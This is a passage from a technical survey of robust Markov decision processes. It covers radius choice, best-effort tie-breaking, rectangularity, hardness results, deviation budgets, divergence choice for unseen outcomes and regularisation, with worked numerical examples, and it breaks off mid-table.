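*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for pole balancing with radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The radius is a total-variation distance, which is half the L1 distance and equals the share of probability that nature may move. The tests added noise to the actions or changed the strength of the push or the length of the pole. Policies trained with too small a radius fitted the original conditions too closely and deteriorated sharply in these tests. The gains from a larger radius levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6.

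Those radii are very large by the earlier calculation. If nature can move 40% of every transition to a zero-reward trap, the effective discount factor is below 0.6 and the planner looks only two or three steps ahead. The policies still work, probably because an action that keeps the pole upright for the next few steps usually keeps it upright for longer too. The policy therefore remains good even though its guarantee becomes very loose. Pole balancing also has no safe option like staying at home, since a planner that does nothing drops the pole, so a benchmark like this can show brittleness but is poorly suited to detecting paralysis.

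A larger radius can also hurt performance by exposing errors in a learned model. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tuning by hand on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper. The experimenters started with a radius of 0.01 and raised it until performance under the nominal conditions collapsed. They attribute such failures to planning that relies on the learned model in situations unlike its training data. They then adjusted a threshold that limits this reliance and raised the radius again until robustness stopped improving. For the hopper, planning further ahead improved robustness at first, but the model's errors compounded beyond 70 steps, so they settled on 40. A collapse at a large radius may therefore occur because the worst case lies where the model's predictions are unreliable, rather than because the planner is too pessimistic.

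### When every policy has the same worst case

A very large set can also leave the planner with no preference between policies. Suppose a robot earns a reward only if it crosses a river by one of two bridges, and the set includes a model in which both are closed. Every policy, including waiting on the bank, then has a robust value of zero. All of them are optimal under the maximin rule, so the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which a program lists the actions.

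*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies such ties with a two-state example. The planner starts in a state with no reward and wants to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per visit. The first action gets there with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0, so neither action works and all policies have a value of 0. The second action is better for every other ξ. When ξ is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, it has a value of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

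They say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for policies that are best-effort and also have the highest robust value, and they prove that one always exists when nature can choose separately for each state. Insisting on such a policy costs nothing in the worst case. The planner can find one by narrowing down the candidates:

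1. Find all the policies with the highest robust value. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. If several tie, keep those with the highest return under the best model in the set. If one remains, it is best-effort.
3. If several still tie, compare how quickly their returns improve as the model moves away from the worst case, and keep those that improve fastest. If necessary, make a similar comparison at the best case.

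Abate and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot sometimes slips and stays where it is. Each direction of movement had two actions, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance could be lower but no higher. Both had the same worst case, so only the second was best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the best-effort action in 21 to 23% of states when the input listed it second, and in 85 to 90% when the input listed it first. Adding the second step of the procedure raised the share to 100% every time. The second step doubled the running time on small grids, from about two seconds to four, and added about 11% on a grid with 10,000 states.

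Earlier work also supports considering more than the worst case when choosing a policy. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the percentile criterion, which maximises a chosen quantile of the return across plausible models, for ignoring the mean even when several policies are optimal. Xu and Mannor's algorithm for uncertain rewards already breaks worst-case ties in favour of the policy with the best nominal performance.

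The nominal model and the best case can lead to different choices. Suppose the planner estimates that the north bridge is open with probability 90% and the south bridge with probability 50%, but the set allows anything from 0 to 95% for the north and from 0 to 100% for the south. Waiting is no longer acceptable under either rule, since trying a bridge is never worse and may be better. Step 2 sends the robot south because the south bridge has the better best case, while the nominal model sends it north. Both choices are best-effort, as each bridge is the better one under some model in the set. If the planner's estimate is trustworthy, it would be better to use it here.

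Tie-breaking also doesn't help with near ties. In the stay-or-venture example with an upper limit of 5.4%, staying has a robust value of 20 and venturing 19.7. The planner therefore stays, even though venturing would earn 13.6 more if the estimate of 1% is right. Abate and colleagues say the next step for their method is to consider policies that are close to optimal in the worst case.

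## Letting nature choose separately in every state

Nature does the most damage if it can use the full radius in every state at once. Rectangularity, the assumption behind the robust Bellman equation, allows this and is a major cause of overconservatism.

### What nature sees before it moves

The robust Bellman equation derived earlier assumes an (s,a)-rectangular set, in which nature chooses the row for each state and action separately. An s-rectangular set is more general. Nature still chooses separately in each state, but the rows for different actions in the same state may be linked.

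Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one leading to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room. After either room, the planner returns to the corridor. The left door leads to the reward with an unknown probability p, and the right door with probability 1 − p. If the planner always opens the left door, nature sets p to 0 and the planner earns nothing. If the planner tosses a coin each time, it finds the reward half the time whatever p is. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 4.87, half of what a planner would earn if it knew which door led to the reward. Every deterministic policy has a robust value of 0, so the best policy must randomise.

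This set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, because p fixes both rows. If nature could choose the two rows separately, it would make both doors lead to the empty room. The coin would then be useless, and the robust value would be 0, even though the reward is behind one of the doors in every model in the original set.

Grand-Clément, whose notes contain a version of this example, explains the difference by comparing two games. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the planner and nature take turns, and nature moves after seeing the action. With an s-rectangular set, they move at the same time, so nature knows the policy's action probabilities but not which action will be drawn. Randomising therefore helps only in the simultaneous game, and with an (s,a)-rectangular set there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

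In each state, the planner needs to mix at most one more action than the number of unknown quantities, so two actions suffice when only p is unknown. The best mixture can require irrational probabilities, though. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and whole-number rewards, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. Randomised policies are also hard to explain in a field like healthcare, where the actions are treatments.

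For s-rectangular sets, the theory also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models. Suppose p can only be 0 or 1, so that the same door always leads to the reward. A planner with a memory can pick a door by coin toss on the first visit, see which room it reaches, and choose correctly from then on. This policy is worth 9.27, compared with 4.87 for the best policy without memory. If the set also contains p = ½, nature chooses it, and the planner learns nothing from seeing where a door leads.

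### Adding up 25 worst cases

The excess caution caused by rectangularity is easiest to see when the rewards are uncertain. Suppose a route passes through 25 states, each visited once, and the planner's estimate of each reward has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the total reward has a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The 5% quantile of that error, the level it falls below only 5% of the time, is −1.645 × 5, or about −8.

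A rectangular set gives each state its own bound and lets nature reach all of them together:

| Method | Bound on the total error |
|---|---|
| 5% quantile of the total | −8 |
| Sum of 25 separate 5% bounds | −41 |
| Sum of 25 bounds that all hold together with 95% probability | −72 |

The second row is 25 × −1.645. In the third, each bound may fail only 0.2% of the time, so each bound is 2.88 standard deviations below the estimate. A later section explains such corrections for coverage. The probability of a total error of −41 or worse is about one in 10 quadrillion.

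This can easily change the decision. If each state has an estimated reward of 1, the route should earn 25, and it earns at least 16.8 with 95% probability. A planner who could take a safe 10 instead would probably choose the route. With separate 5% bounds, the route appears to lose 16, so the planner takes the 10. The gap widens on longer routes, because the true 5% shortfall below the expected total grows with the square root of the number of states, while the sum of the separate shortfalls grows in proportion to that number.

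Letting nature choose independently in every state is closer to assuming that the errors move together than to assuming that they are statistically independent. If all 25 estimates shared a single error, for example because they came from the same faulty sensor, the 5% quantile of the total really would be −41. A rectangular set is therefore much less overcautious when the errors have a common cause that pushes them all in the harmful direction.

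### Shared parameters and broken plans

A common cause can also help in one state and harm in another. Suppose a trader works at the beach or in town, each with probability ½. At the beach the trader sells ice cream, earning 1 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. In town the trader can rest and earn 0, or sell umbrellas, earning 1 if it rains and losing 1 if it is dry. The chance of rain, p, is the same in both places and could be anything from 0 to 1.

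If the trader sells umbrellas on half of the days in town, the expected earnings are

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14$$

whatever p is. The umbrellas insure the ice cream. A rectangular set has no room for this hedge, since nature can choose rain at the beach and sunshine in town. The trader then rests in town and has a robust value of 0. The numbers come from Grand-Clément, who uses them to show that with a shared parameter the best policy may depend on where the process starts.

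Once the trader arrives in town, selling umbrellas half the time could still lose ½ on average, while resting loses nothing, so a trader who applies the maximin rule again there will rest. But if the trader always rests in town, the original guarantee of ¼ falls to 0, because it depended on carrying out the whole plan.

The economists Epstein and Schneider (2003) gave the main argument for rectangularity other than computational convenience. Their decision maker holds a set of beliefs about the whole future, updates each belief by Bayes' rule, and judges every plan by its worst expected result. A rectangular set contains every combination of one belief about the next step with other beliefs about what follows. The worst case for the whole plan is then the worst next step followed by the worst continuation, so the decision maker has no reason to abandon the plan later. Goyal and Grand-Clément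 (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Epstein and Schneider with introducing s-rectangular sets.

Grand-Clément proves a related result for MDPs with at least two states and two actions. A closed convex ambiguity set must be s-rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from all starting distributions at once.

The weight of this argument depends on whether the planner can commit. A company that installs a fixed control program can get the trader's ¼, because nobody reconsiders the plan halfway through. A planner who will reconsider cannot get the ¼, so the rectangular value of 0 is the accurate forecast. But rectangularity achieves this consistency by adding models to the set, and in the 25-state example the added models include the ones in which everything goes wrong together.

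### Why coupled sets are hard

A coupled set is one in which nature's choice in one state limits its choices in others. Grand-Clément shows that the usual robust Bellman equation does not work for such sets in general. Its solution equals the true robust value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the convex hull of the set (the set together with all mixtures of its models) is s-rectangular.

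Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard for general convex ambiguity sets. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from integer programming, which asks whether whole numbers can satisfy a list of linear constraints. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the proof as turning an integer program with m constraints into an ambiguity set with m linear constraints.

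The unknown probabilities represent the program's variables, so the construction must make nature set each one to exactly 0 or 1. One way to do this is to let the same probability x govern two moves in a row and pay a reward only if the first move succeeds and the second fails. The probability of this is x(1 − x), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Nature can then hold the planner's return to zero if and only if the integer program has a solution. The construction fails with a rectangular set because nature could use a different x for each move.

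Another proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Goh and colleagues, needs no actions. A process moves between n towns along given roads and earns 1 whenever it is home. Nature chooses the probabilities of the moves, but the probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1, so nature cannot choose the probabilities of leaving each town separately. Under this constraint, the process takes at most n steps on average to return home. Nature can hold the total discounted reward down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some tour visits every town once before coming home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

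These proofs don't cover cases where a policy is easy to evaluate. If the set is a short list of models, the planner can compute a policy's return under each one and take the lowest. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy without memory can still be NP-hard with only two models. The proof uses a series of stages, each with a weight and two actions. One action incurs a cost equal to the weight under the first model and no cost under the second, and the other action does the reverse. The worst-case cost is therefore the larger of the two models' total costs. It equals half the total weight only if the weights can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and finding such a division is NP-hard.

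A planner could balance the two sums without solving the problem by tossing a coin at every stage. Li prevents this with a second decision at each stage, which adds a cost whenever the planner randomises.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help either. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that for finite lists of models, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, it is NP-hard to get within ε of the optimum for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this bound is about 8.6, when the total cost ranges from 0 to 20.

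They also prove hardness for (s,a)-rectangular transition probabilities combined with a finite list of possible cost functions. This is surprising because coupled costs are manageable when the transition probabilities are known, and rectangular transition probabilities are manageable when the costs are known. The result matters for planners who must keep several costs under their limits at once, since they have to guard against the worst cost function on such a list.

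Several earlier papers, including one of Kitamura's own, had claimed that a gradient method, which improves a policy by small steps, finds a nearly optimal policy for any closed ambiguity set if it can compute the worst model. Kitamura and colleagues refute this with an example that has three states and two models. In it, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is better than every policy close to it, so the method gets stuck there, although another policy costs only 0.1. The method does work under extra conditions, for example if every policy has a unique worst-case transition model. But Li proves that if the set is a finite list and every policy has a unique worst model, all policies must share the same one, and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

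### Limiting how often nature may deviate

One way to keep nature from choosing the worst case in every state is to limit how many times the parameters can differ from their nominal values. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) allows at most D such deviations. Setting D = 0 gives the nominal problem, and a large enough D gives the usual rectangular one.

If nature must pick the D deviating states in advance, the problem is NP-hard, even when each state's possible parameters form a single line segment. It is tractable if only the rewards can deviate. Mannor, Mebel and Xu also give a version that is tractable with uncertain transition probabilities. In this version, nature decides as the process unfolds, the limit applies to the number of time steps with a deviation, and the planner learns after each step whether one occurred.

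The planner then treats the number of deviations nature has left, d, as part of the state. Let $N_t(s,a,d)$ be the reward from action a in state s plus the expected value at the next step, under the nominal parameters and with d deviations left. Let $W_t(s,a,d)$ be the lowest value this sum can take under any parameters allowed in state s. For d ≥ 1, the recursion is

$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\big\{\, N_t(s,a,d),\; W_t(s,a,d-1) \,\big\}$$

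At each step, nature either follows the nominal model and keeps its remaining budget of d deviations, or deviates and has d − 1 left. When d is 0, only the nominal term remains. The planner works backwards from the last step, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the budget. Once d is part of the state, nature can again make each choice separately, so this is rectangular planning on a larger set of states.

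In stay or venture, suppose the chance of falling is nominally 1% and can rise to 20% on at most D steps:

| Deviations allowed | Robust value of venturing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | venture |
| 1 | 27.5 | venture |
| 2 | 22.9 | venture |
| 3 | 19.4 | stay |
| no limit | 8.3 | stay |

Staying is worth 20 throughout. Nature uses its deviations immediately, because the planner has the most to lose at the beginning. The limit on deviations, D, prevents paralysis only if it is 2 or less, so the planner has to justify the choice of D as well as the 20%.

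Mannor, Mebel and Xu offer a way to choose D. If deviations occur independently with known probabilities that add up to m, then with probability at least 1 − δ their number is at most

$$m + \tfrac13 L\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + 18\,m/L}\right), \qquad L = \log(1/\delta)$$

With 25 steps and a 5% chance of a deviation at each, m is 1.25. For δ = 5% the formula gives 5.2, so the planner guards against five deviations instead of 25. An exact calculation gives three, so the formula's bound is higher than necessary.

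They tested the method on a shop that plans its stock for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items, buys them for 5 and sells them for 50. About ten customers come on an ordinary day, but 20 come at once on a rush day. Holding n items costs 2n², and turning away n customers costs 7n². Preparing for a rush every day is therefore expensive. The best stock would be 18 items if every day were a rush. On a day with ten customers, though, a stock of 18 loses 198, while a stock of ten earns 250.

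The experiment used three rush probabilities and 100,000 simulated runs. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as an optimal policy that knew the rush probability. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, though, as the guarantee assumes.

The method suits passing shocks, such as storms and market crashes, better than estimation errors. If the estimate of p is 1% and the truth is 10%, the error affects every venture, and a budget of two deviations doesn't cover it. The planner may not notice, because a venture that ends safely looks the same at 1% and at 10%. Mannor, Mebel and Xu extend the method to small, frequent deviations, each of which uses only a fraction of a unit of budget, but a persistent error still uses some at every step.

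### Factor models

Another approach is to suppose that a few underlying factors drive all the transition probabilities. In the model that Goyal and Grand-Clément study, each row is a weighted average of r factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s')$$

Each factor $w_i$ is an unknown probability distribution over next states, and the weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and sum to 1. In a medical model, the factors could be a few typical courses of a disease, and the patient's condition and treatment would determine the weights. A change in one factor affects every row that uses it.

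This form alone doesn't make the problem easier, because with one factor for every state and action it can describe any ambiguity set, including those that make the problem NP-hard. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore assume that nature chooses each factor separately from the others, which they call r-rectangularity. Under this assumption a deterministic optimal policy exists, and a form of robust value iteration finds it efficiently. In two computational examples, their policy had a better worst-case return than a policy based on an s-rectangular set, and also did better under the nominal model and in simulation.

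It is tempting to credit the coupling for this, but a short calculation shows that it can't be responsible. Let v be the robust values of the states, and suppose that rewards depend only on the state and action. The worst expected next value for a row is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\; \min_{w_i} \sum_{s'} w_i(s')\, v(s')$$

The inner minimum is the same for every state and action, so the same version of each factor is worst everywhere. Letting nature choose a different version for each row would therefore not change the robust value, which equals that of an (s,a)-rectangular set made of the same rows. Any advantage over another rectangular set must come from the size and shape of the sets of rows.

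The calculation also shows which shared parameters the model can't handle. In the trader's problem, the worst weather is rain at the beach and sunshine in town, and the hedge works because these conflict. Under r-rectangularity, such a conflict never arises. Kumar and colleagues cite a broader result from a 2024 paper by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, which finds that r-rectangular sets and k-rectangular sets, a later proposal by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, are either equivalent to s-rectangular sets or intractable.

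### One radius for the whole table

Kumar and colleagues keep the coupling and restrict the shape of the set instead. Their set contains every transition table whose total Lp distance from the nominal table is at most β. For p = 2, this is the straight-line distance between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. A large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others.

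One argument for non-rectangular sets is based on volume. The smallest rectangular set that contains a ball is larger than the ball by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. In 25 dimensions, a ball fills only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the cube around it. But volume exaggerates the benefit, because the robust value depends only on the worst point in the set. For a sum of 25 errors, the worst total in the cube is only five times the worst total in the ball.

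In the 25-state example, a ball that contains all the errors with 95% probability has a radius of 6.1. Nature does the most damage by spreading the error evenly, at −1.23 per state, for a total of about −31. That is less than half the size of the −72 total from separate bounds with the same coverage, but still far from the true quantile of −8.

To evaluate a policy, Kumar and colleagues split nature's problem in two. Nature first divides the total radius among the states and actions, and then faces an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set with those radii. They show that the worst table has a simple form:

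$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \hat P(s'\mid s,a) - b(s,a)\,k(s')$$

Here $\hat P$ is the nominal model, b(s,a) is the amount of the radius that nature assigns to each row, and k(s′) describes which next states lose probability and which gain it. The pattern k is the same in every row. Nature assigns more of the radius to rows that the policy uses often, and shifts probability towards states with low values.

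The algorithm searches for the difference between the nominal and the robust return, halving the remaining range with each guess. Checking a guess requires solving another optimisation problem, which Kumar and colleagues do approximately for p = 2, using eigenvectors. In their tests the method did far better than random sampling in the same amount of time. A general-purpose optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. Kumar and colleagues call these sets "potentially tractable", which seems right because the proof of fast convergence assumes that every check is exact.

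Finding the best policy is less settled. Kumar and colleagues bound the number of steps their gradient method needs, but the bound relies on one of the general claims that Kitamura and colleagues refuted. The method may still work here if the sets meet one of the extra conditions, such as having a unique worst transition model for every policy.

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the radius is small enough for every table in the ball to contain valid probabilities. This assumption fails when a nominal probability is zero, because any ball around it includes negative numbers. Tables estimated from data usually contain many zeros, since most recorded moves lead to only a few of the possible states.

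## Distances between models and outcomes never observed

The way the planner measures the distance between two models determines whether nature can give a positive probability to an outcome that isn't in the data. It also affects how heavily the planner weighs risks that do appear in the data.

### What nature can do with a small radius

We only need to look at one row of the transition model. Let q be the nominal row, p the row that nature picks, v the values of the next states and r the radius. The forward KL divergence D(p‖q) measures how far p is from q, and the reverse KL divergence D(q‖p) swaps the two. The last column gives the loss, which is how far nature can lower the expected next value.

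| Set | What nature may do | Loss for a small radius r |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | change each probability by up to r | r × (sum of the upper half of the values − sum of the lower half) |
| Total variation | move up to r of probability in total | r × range of the values |
| Chi-squared | make changes whose squares, each divided by the nominal probability, sum to at most r | √r × standard deviation of the values |
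| KL, either direction | make changes that keep the divergence at or below r | √(2r) × standard deviation of the values |
| Wasserstein | move probability between states, as long as amount times distance sums to at most r | r × steepest fall in value per unit of distance |
| Mixture | replace a share r of the nominal row with another candidate row | r × (nominal expectation − lowest expectation under any candidate) |

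For total variation, the range runs from the best state the action can lead to down to the worst state anywhere in the model.

Interval sets become very large when there are many next states, even with a small radius. With 100 equally likely next states and a radius of one percentage point, nature can cut the probability of the better 50 states to zero and double the probability of the other 50. This moves half of the total probability, whereas a total variation radius of 0.01 lets nature move only 1%. Ou and Bi cite a 2019 result that limits on each probability are likely to work better than L1 limits when only a few states have any value.

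The standard deviation comes from an identity for the chi-squared divergence that appears in a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*:

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{(p(s')-q(s'))^2}{q(s')} \;=\; \max_f \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_q[f]}$$

Here f can be any assignment of numbers to the states, including the values v. The squared loss divided by the variance of v therefore cannot exceed the divergence, so the loss is at most √r times the standard deviation of v. Nature reaches this limit by lowering the probabilities of above-average states and raising those of below-average ones, each in proportion to the state's distance from the average. This works as long as no probability would become negative. For rows that are close together, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, which explains the √(2r).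 In the earlier three-state example, a KL radius of 0.123 lowered the expectation by 2.0, and the formula gives 1.9.

If an action always leads to the same state under the nominal model, the value of the next state has a standard deviation of zero, so nature cannot change the outcome under a chi-squared or forward KL limit. Under total variation, nature can still move probability r to the worst state. Suppose that in stay or venture the planner now doubts both actions, and the nominal chance of falling is 0 for staying and 1% for venturing. With a forward KL radius of 0.05, nature can raise the chance of falling to 5.5% for venturing but cannot raise it for staying, so the planner stays. With a total variation radius of 0.05, nature can also make a planner who stays fall with probability 5%. Staying then has a robust value of 10.3 and venturing 18.7, so the planner ventures.

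### A trap that nobody has seen

Suppose that 100 recorded moves led 60 times to a state worth 10, 40 times to a state worth 9, and never to a trap worth 0. The nominal row is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the nominal expectation is 9.6. With a radius of 0.05, the worst cases are:

| Set | Probability of the trap | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 5% | 9.10 |
| Reverse KL | 4.7% | 9.12 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 9.44 |
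| Chi-squared | 0 | 9.49 |

The forward divergence contains the term p log(p/q) for each state, which is infinite if q is zero and p is not. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite in that case because it divides by q. Under either limit, the expectation therefore cannot fall below 9, the value of the worst state with nonzero q, however large the radius. Under total variation, a large enough radius brings the expectation down to 0.

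In the reverse divergence, the term for the trap is 0 × log(0/p), which counts as zero. Only taking probability away from outcomes that did occur uses up the radius. At any radius above 0.0013, nature gives the trap some probability, and the loss then grows roughly in proportion to the radius, so the √(2r) formula no longer applies.

Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that a reverse KL set is a likelihood region. It contains the models under which the recorded data are not much less likely than under the nominal model. A trap with a probability of 1% would not appear in 100 moves more than a third of the time, so the region reasonably includes models with such a trap. A radius of 0.05 is large for 100 moves, since it admits models under which the data are about 150 times less likely. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*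 (2016) gives a rule for computing the radius from the number of observations, which the next section covers.

After 19 ventures without a fall, the estimated chance of falling is zero, and the planner won't choose to stay at any forward KL radius. With the reverse divergence, the planner stays once the radius exceeds 0.054. If the true chance of falling is 1%, 19 ventures pass without a fall 83% of the time, and the forward KL set then excludes the true model at every radius. Its coverage, the probability that it contains the true model, is therefore at most 17%.

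Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, sort divergences by this behaviour. They say that a divergence can "pop" an outcome if nature can give a positive probability to something with a nominal probability of zero, and can "suppress" one if nature can do the opposite. Many divergences have the form

$$\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}\right)$$

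for some convex function φ. Such a divergence can pop outcomes if φ(t)/t stays finite as t grows, and can suppress them if φ(t) stays finite as t approaches zero. Forward KL can suppress but not pop, reverse KL can pop but not suppress, and total variation can do both. The sum of the two KL directions, known as the J-divergence, can do neither. When popping is possible, nature uses it only for the worst outcome available.

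Papers don't name these distances consistently. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish Pearson's chi-squared distance, which divides by the nominal probabilities as above, from Neyman's, which divides by the new ones and can therefore allow models that give the trap positive probability. Love and Bayraksan call Neyman's version the chi-squared distance and Pearson's the modified chi-squared distance. They also note that several papers use "KL divergence" for the reverse direction. Anyone using a published method therefore has to check the formula to know whether it allows positive probability on unseen outcomes.

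Love and Bayraksan tried several divergences on a small power-generation planning problem with six scenarios. In one run, the data contained every scenario once except the most expensive, which never appeared. The worst case under reverse KL still gave the missing scenario a probability of 63%. The probability is high because five observations provide very little information, which makes the radius for 95% confidence large.

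They advise avoiding divergences that can pop when the scenarios come strictly from observation and have little theory behind them. They find popping more attractive when experts have added scenarios of interest to the observed ones. This makes sense in that the worst case can only include listed outcomes. But a planner with little theory also has little reason to believe that the data include the worst that can happen. Avoiding popping in that case improves the calculated robust value but doesn't make the plan safer.

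Letting nature reach every listed state also has a drawback. Total variation treats all unobserved states alike, so the loss depends on the worst state listed. If the trap were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the same radius of 0.05 would lower the expectation from 9.6 to −40.9. The planner can limit this loss by ruling out physically impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping to another floor.

Another option is to change the nominal row. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a version of their likelihood region with a prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the counts. Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome gives the trap a nominal probability of 1/103. A forward KL radius of 0.05 then lets nature raise this probability to 5.2%, which lowers the expectation to 9.06. Three imaginary observations added to 100 real ones therefore affect the result more here than the direction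 of the divergence does.

### Nearby states and candidate models

The Wasserstein distance takes unseen states into account and treats a shift of probability to a distant state as a larger change than the same shift to a nearby one. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving sand takes work equal to its amount times the distance it travels. If value never falls by more than L per metre, moving to any distribution within Wasserstein distance r can lower the expected value by at most L × r.

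Suppose the two observed states are 1 metre apart and the radius is 0.1. If the trap is 2 metres from both, nature can move 0.05 of the probability into it, and the expectation falls to 9.1. If the trap is 20 metres away, moving probability there from the best state lowers the value by only 0.5 per metre, while moving it to the second-best state lowers the value by 1 per metre. Nature therefore moves probability to the second-best state instead, and the expectation is 9.5. A planner using this set guards against an unseen hole beside the usual path before one at the far end of the building.

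This requires a distance that reflects where the system could end up. For example, two positions on either side of a wall may be 10 centimetres apart even though a robot can't pass from one to the other.

The Wasserstein distance is particularly useful when the state is continuous, such as a position. A new transition then almost never lands exactly on a recorded state, but a forward KL set around the data contains only models whose transitions lead to recorded states. Ou and Bi list this restriction as a weakness of φ-divergences generally, but it doesn't apply to total variation or reverse KL.

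With mixture sets, the planner writes down a few candidate models and lets nature combine them. An unseen trap counts only if at least one candidate gives it a positive probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already suggested a short list of candidate rows, which multiplies the work of the robust Bellman equation by the length of the list. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, build their whole method on such mixtures:

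$$\mathcal{P}_s = \Big\{ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, P_k(\cdot \mid s, \cdot) \;:\; w \in W \Big\}$$

The $P_k$ are the candidate models, and $W$ is the set of weights that nature may use to mix them. If $W$ contains all possible weights, nature can put all the weight on any one candidate. A smaller $W$ restricts nature to mixtures close to a preferred one.

One of their examples is a supply chain with an unknown customer arrival rate, where the planner could use three candidates for low, normal and peak demand. Another is a drone flying in changing wind. In both cases a simulator with a handful of physical parameters generates every transition, so a few parameter settings describe the uncertainty better than a ball around each row. Nature may still choose different weights in every state, so it can combine weak demand when the shelves are full with peak demand when they are empty.

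Li and colleagues' method needs only samples from the candidate simulators and never stores a transition table. To reach an error of ε, it needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate, even without robustness. Earlier methods for continuous states had such a guarantee only if the ambiguity set was very small or the discount factor was low, and some could diverge.

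### Robustness as a penalty

A planner could reproduce the effect of any loss in the table by solving an ordinary Bellman equation with the loss subtracted as a penalty. This is a form of regularisation, a common technique in statistics and machine learning that adds a penalty to an objective to keep the solution from relying too heavily on the data. Chi-squared sets correspond roughly to penalising the standard deviation, and Wasserstein sets to penalising steep changes in value.

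Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove an exact version of this for MDPs. Their sets are balls around the nominal rewards and the nominal transition probabilities in each state, with radii $\alpha^r$ and $\alpha^P$. The worst case of a linear function over a ball is its value at the centre minus the radius times a norm. The robust Bellman equation therefore becomes

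$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s}\Big\{ \text{nominal value of } \pi_s \;-\; \alpha^r \|\pi_s\| \;-\; \gamma\,\alpha^P \|v\|\,\|\pi_s\| \Big\}$$

where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state s, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. This norm is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.71 if it divides its choices evenly between two. The planner benefits from mixing because nature has one radius for all the actions in a state and would otherwise spend it entirely on the action the planner takes.

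The first penalty depends only on the policy and covers uncertain rewards, while the second also depends on the values and covers uncertain transitions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward a policy for being random, usually through its entropy, and people have observed that the resulting policies hold up well when conditions change. Derman and colleagues show that a penalty on the policy alone is equivalent to robustness against uncertain rewards, but it does not cover uncertain transitions.

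The penalty also reduces computation time. On a grid of 25 squares, evaluating a fixed policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an algorithm that solved a minimisation problem at every update. Both methods gave the same values. The fast specialised methods described earlier would presumably narrow this gap.

The formula is simple partly because nature can choose rows that are not probability distributions. The entries of a perturbed row don't have to sum to 1, so the second penalty depends on the size of the values, not their spread. If every next state is worth 10, moving probability between states doesn't change the expected value, but the penalty is still positive.

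It also keeps the permitted radius small. A row could sum to as much as 1 + $\alpha^P\sqrt{S}$, where S is the number of states, and this must not cancel out the discounting. Derman and colleagues therefore require $\alpha^P$ to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.01 for 25 states and γ = 0.95. A further condition can lower this limit.

### How much data each distance needs

A planner who works from samples also has to estimate the nominal model well enough to find a good robust policy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples this takes. They assumed a simulator that can draw a next state from the nominal model for any state and action. The goal is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with S states and A actions, the requirements are:

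| Problem | Samples needed | With γ = 0.99, relative to an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
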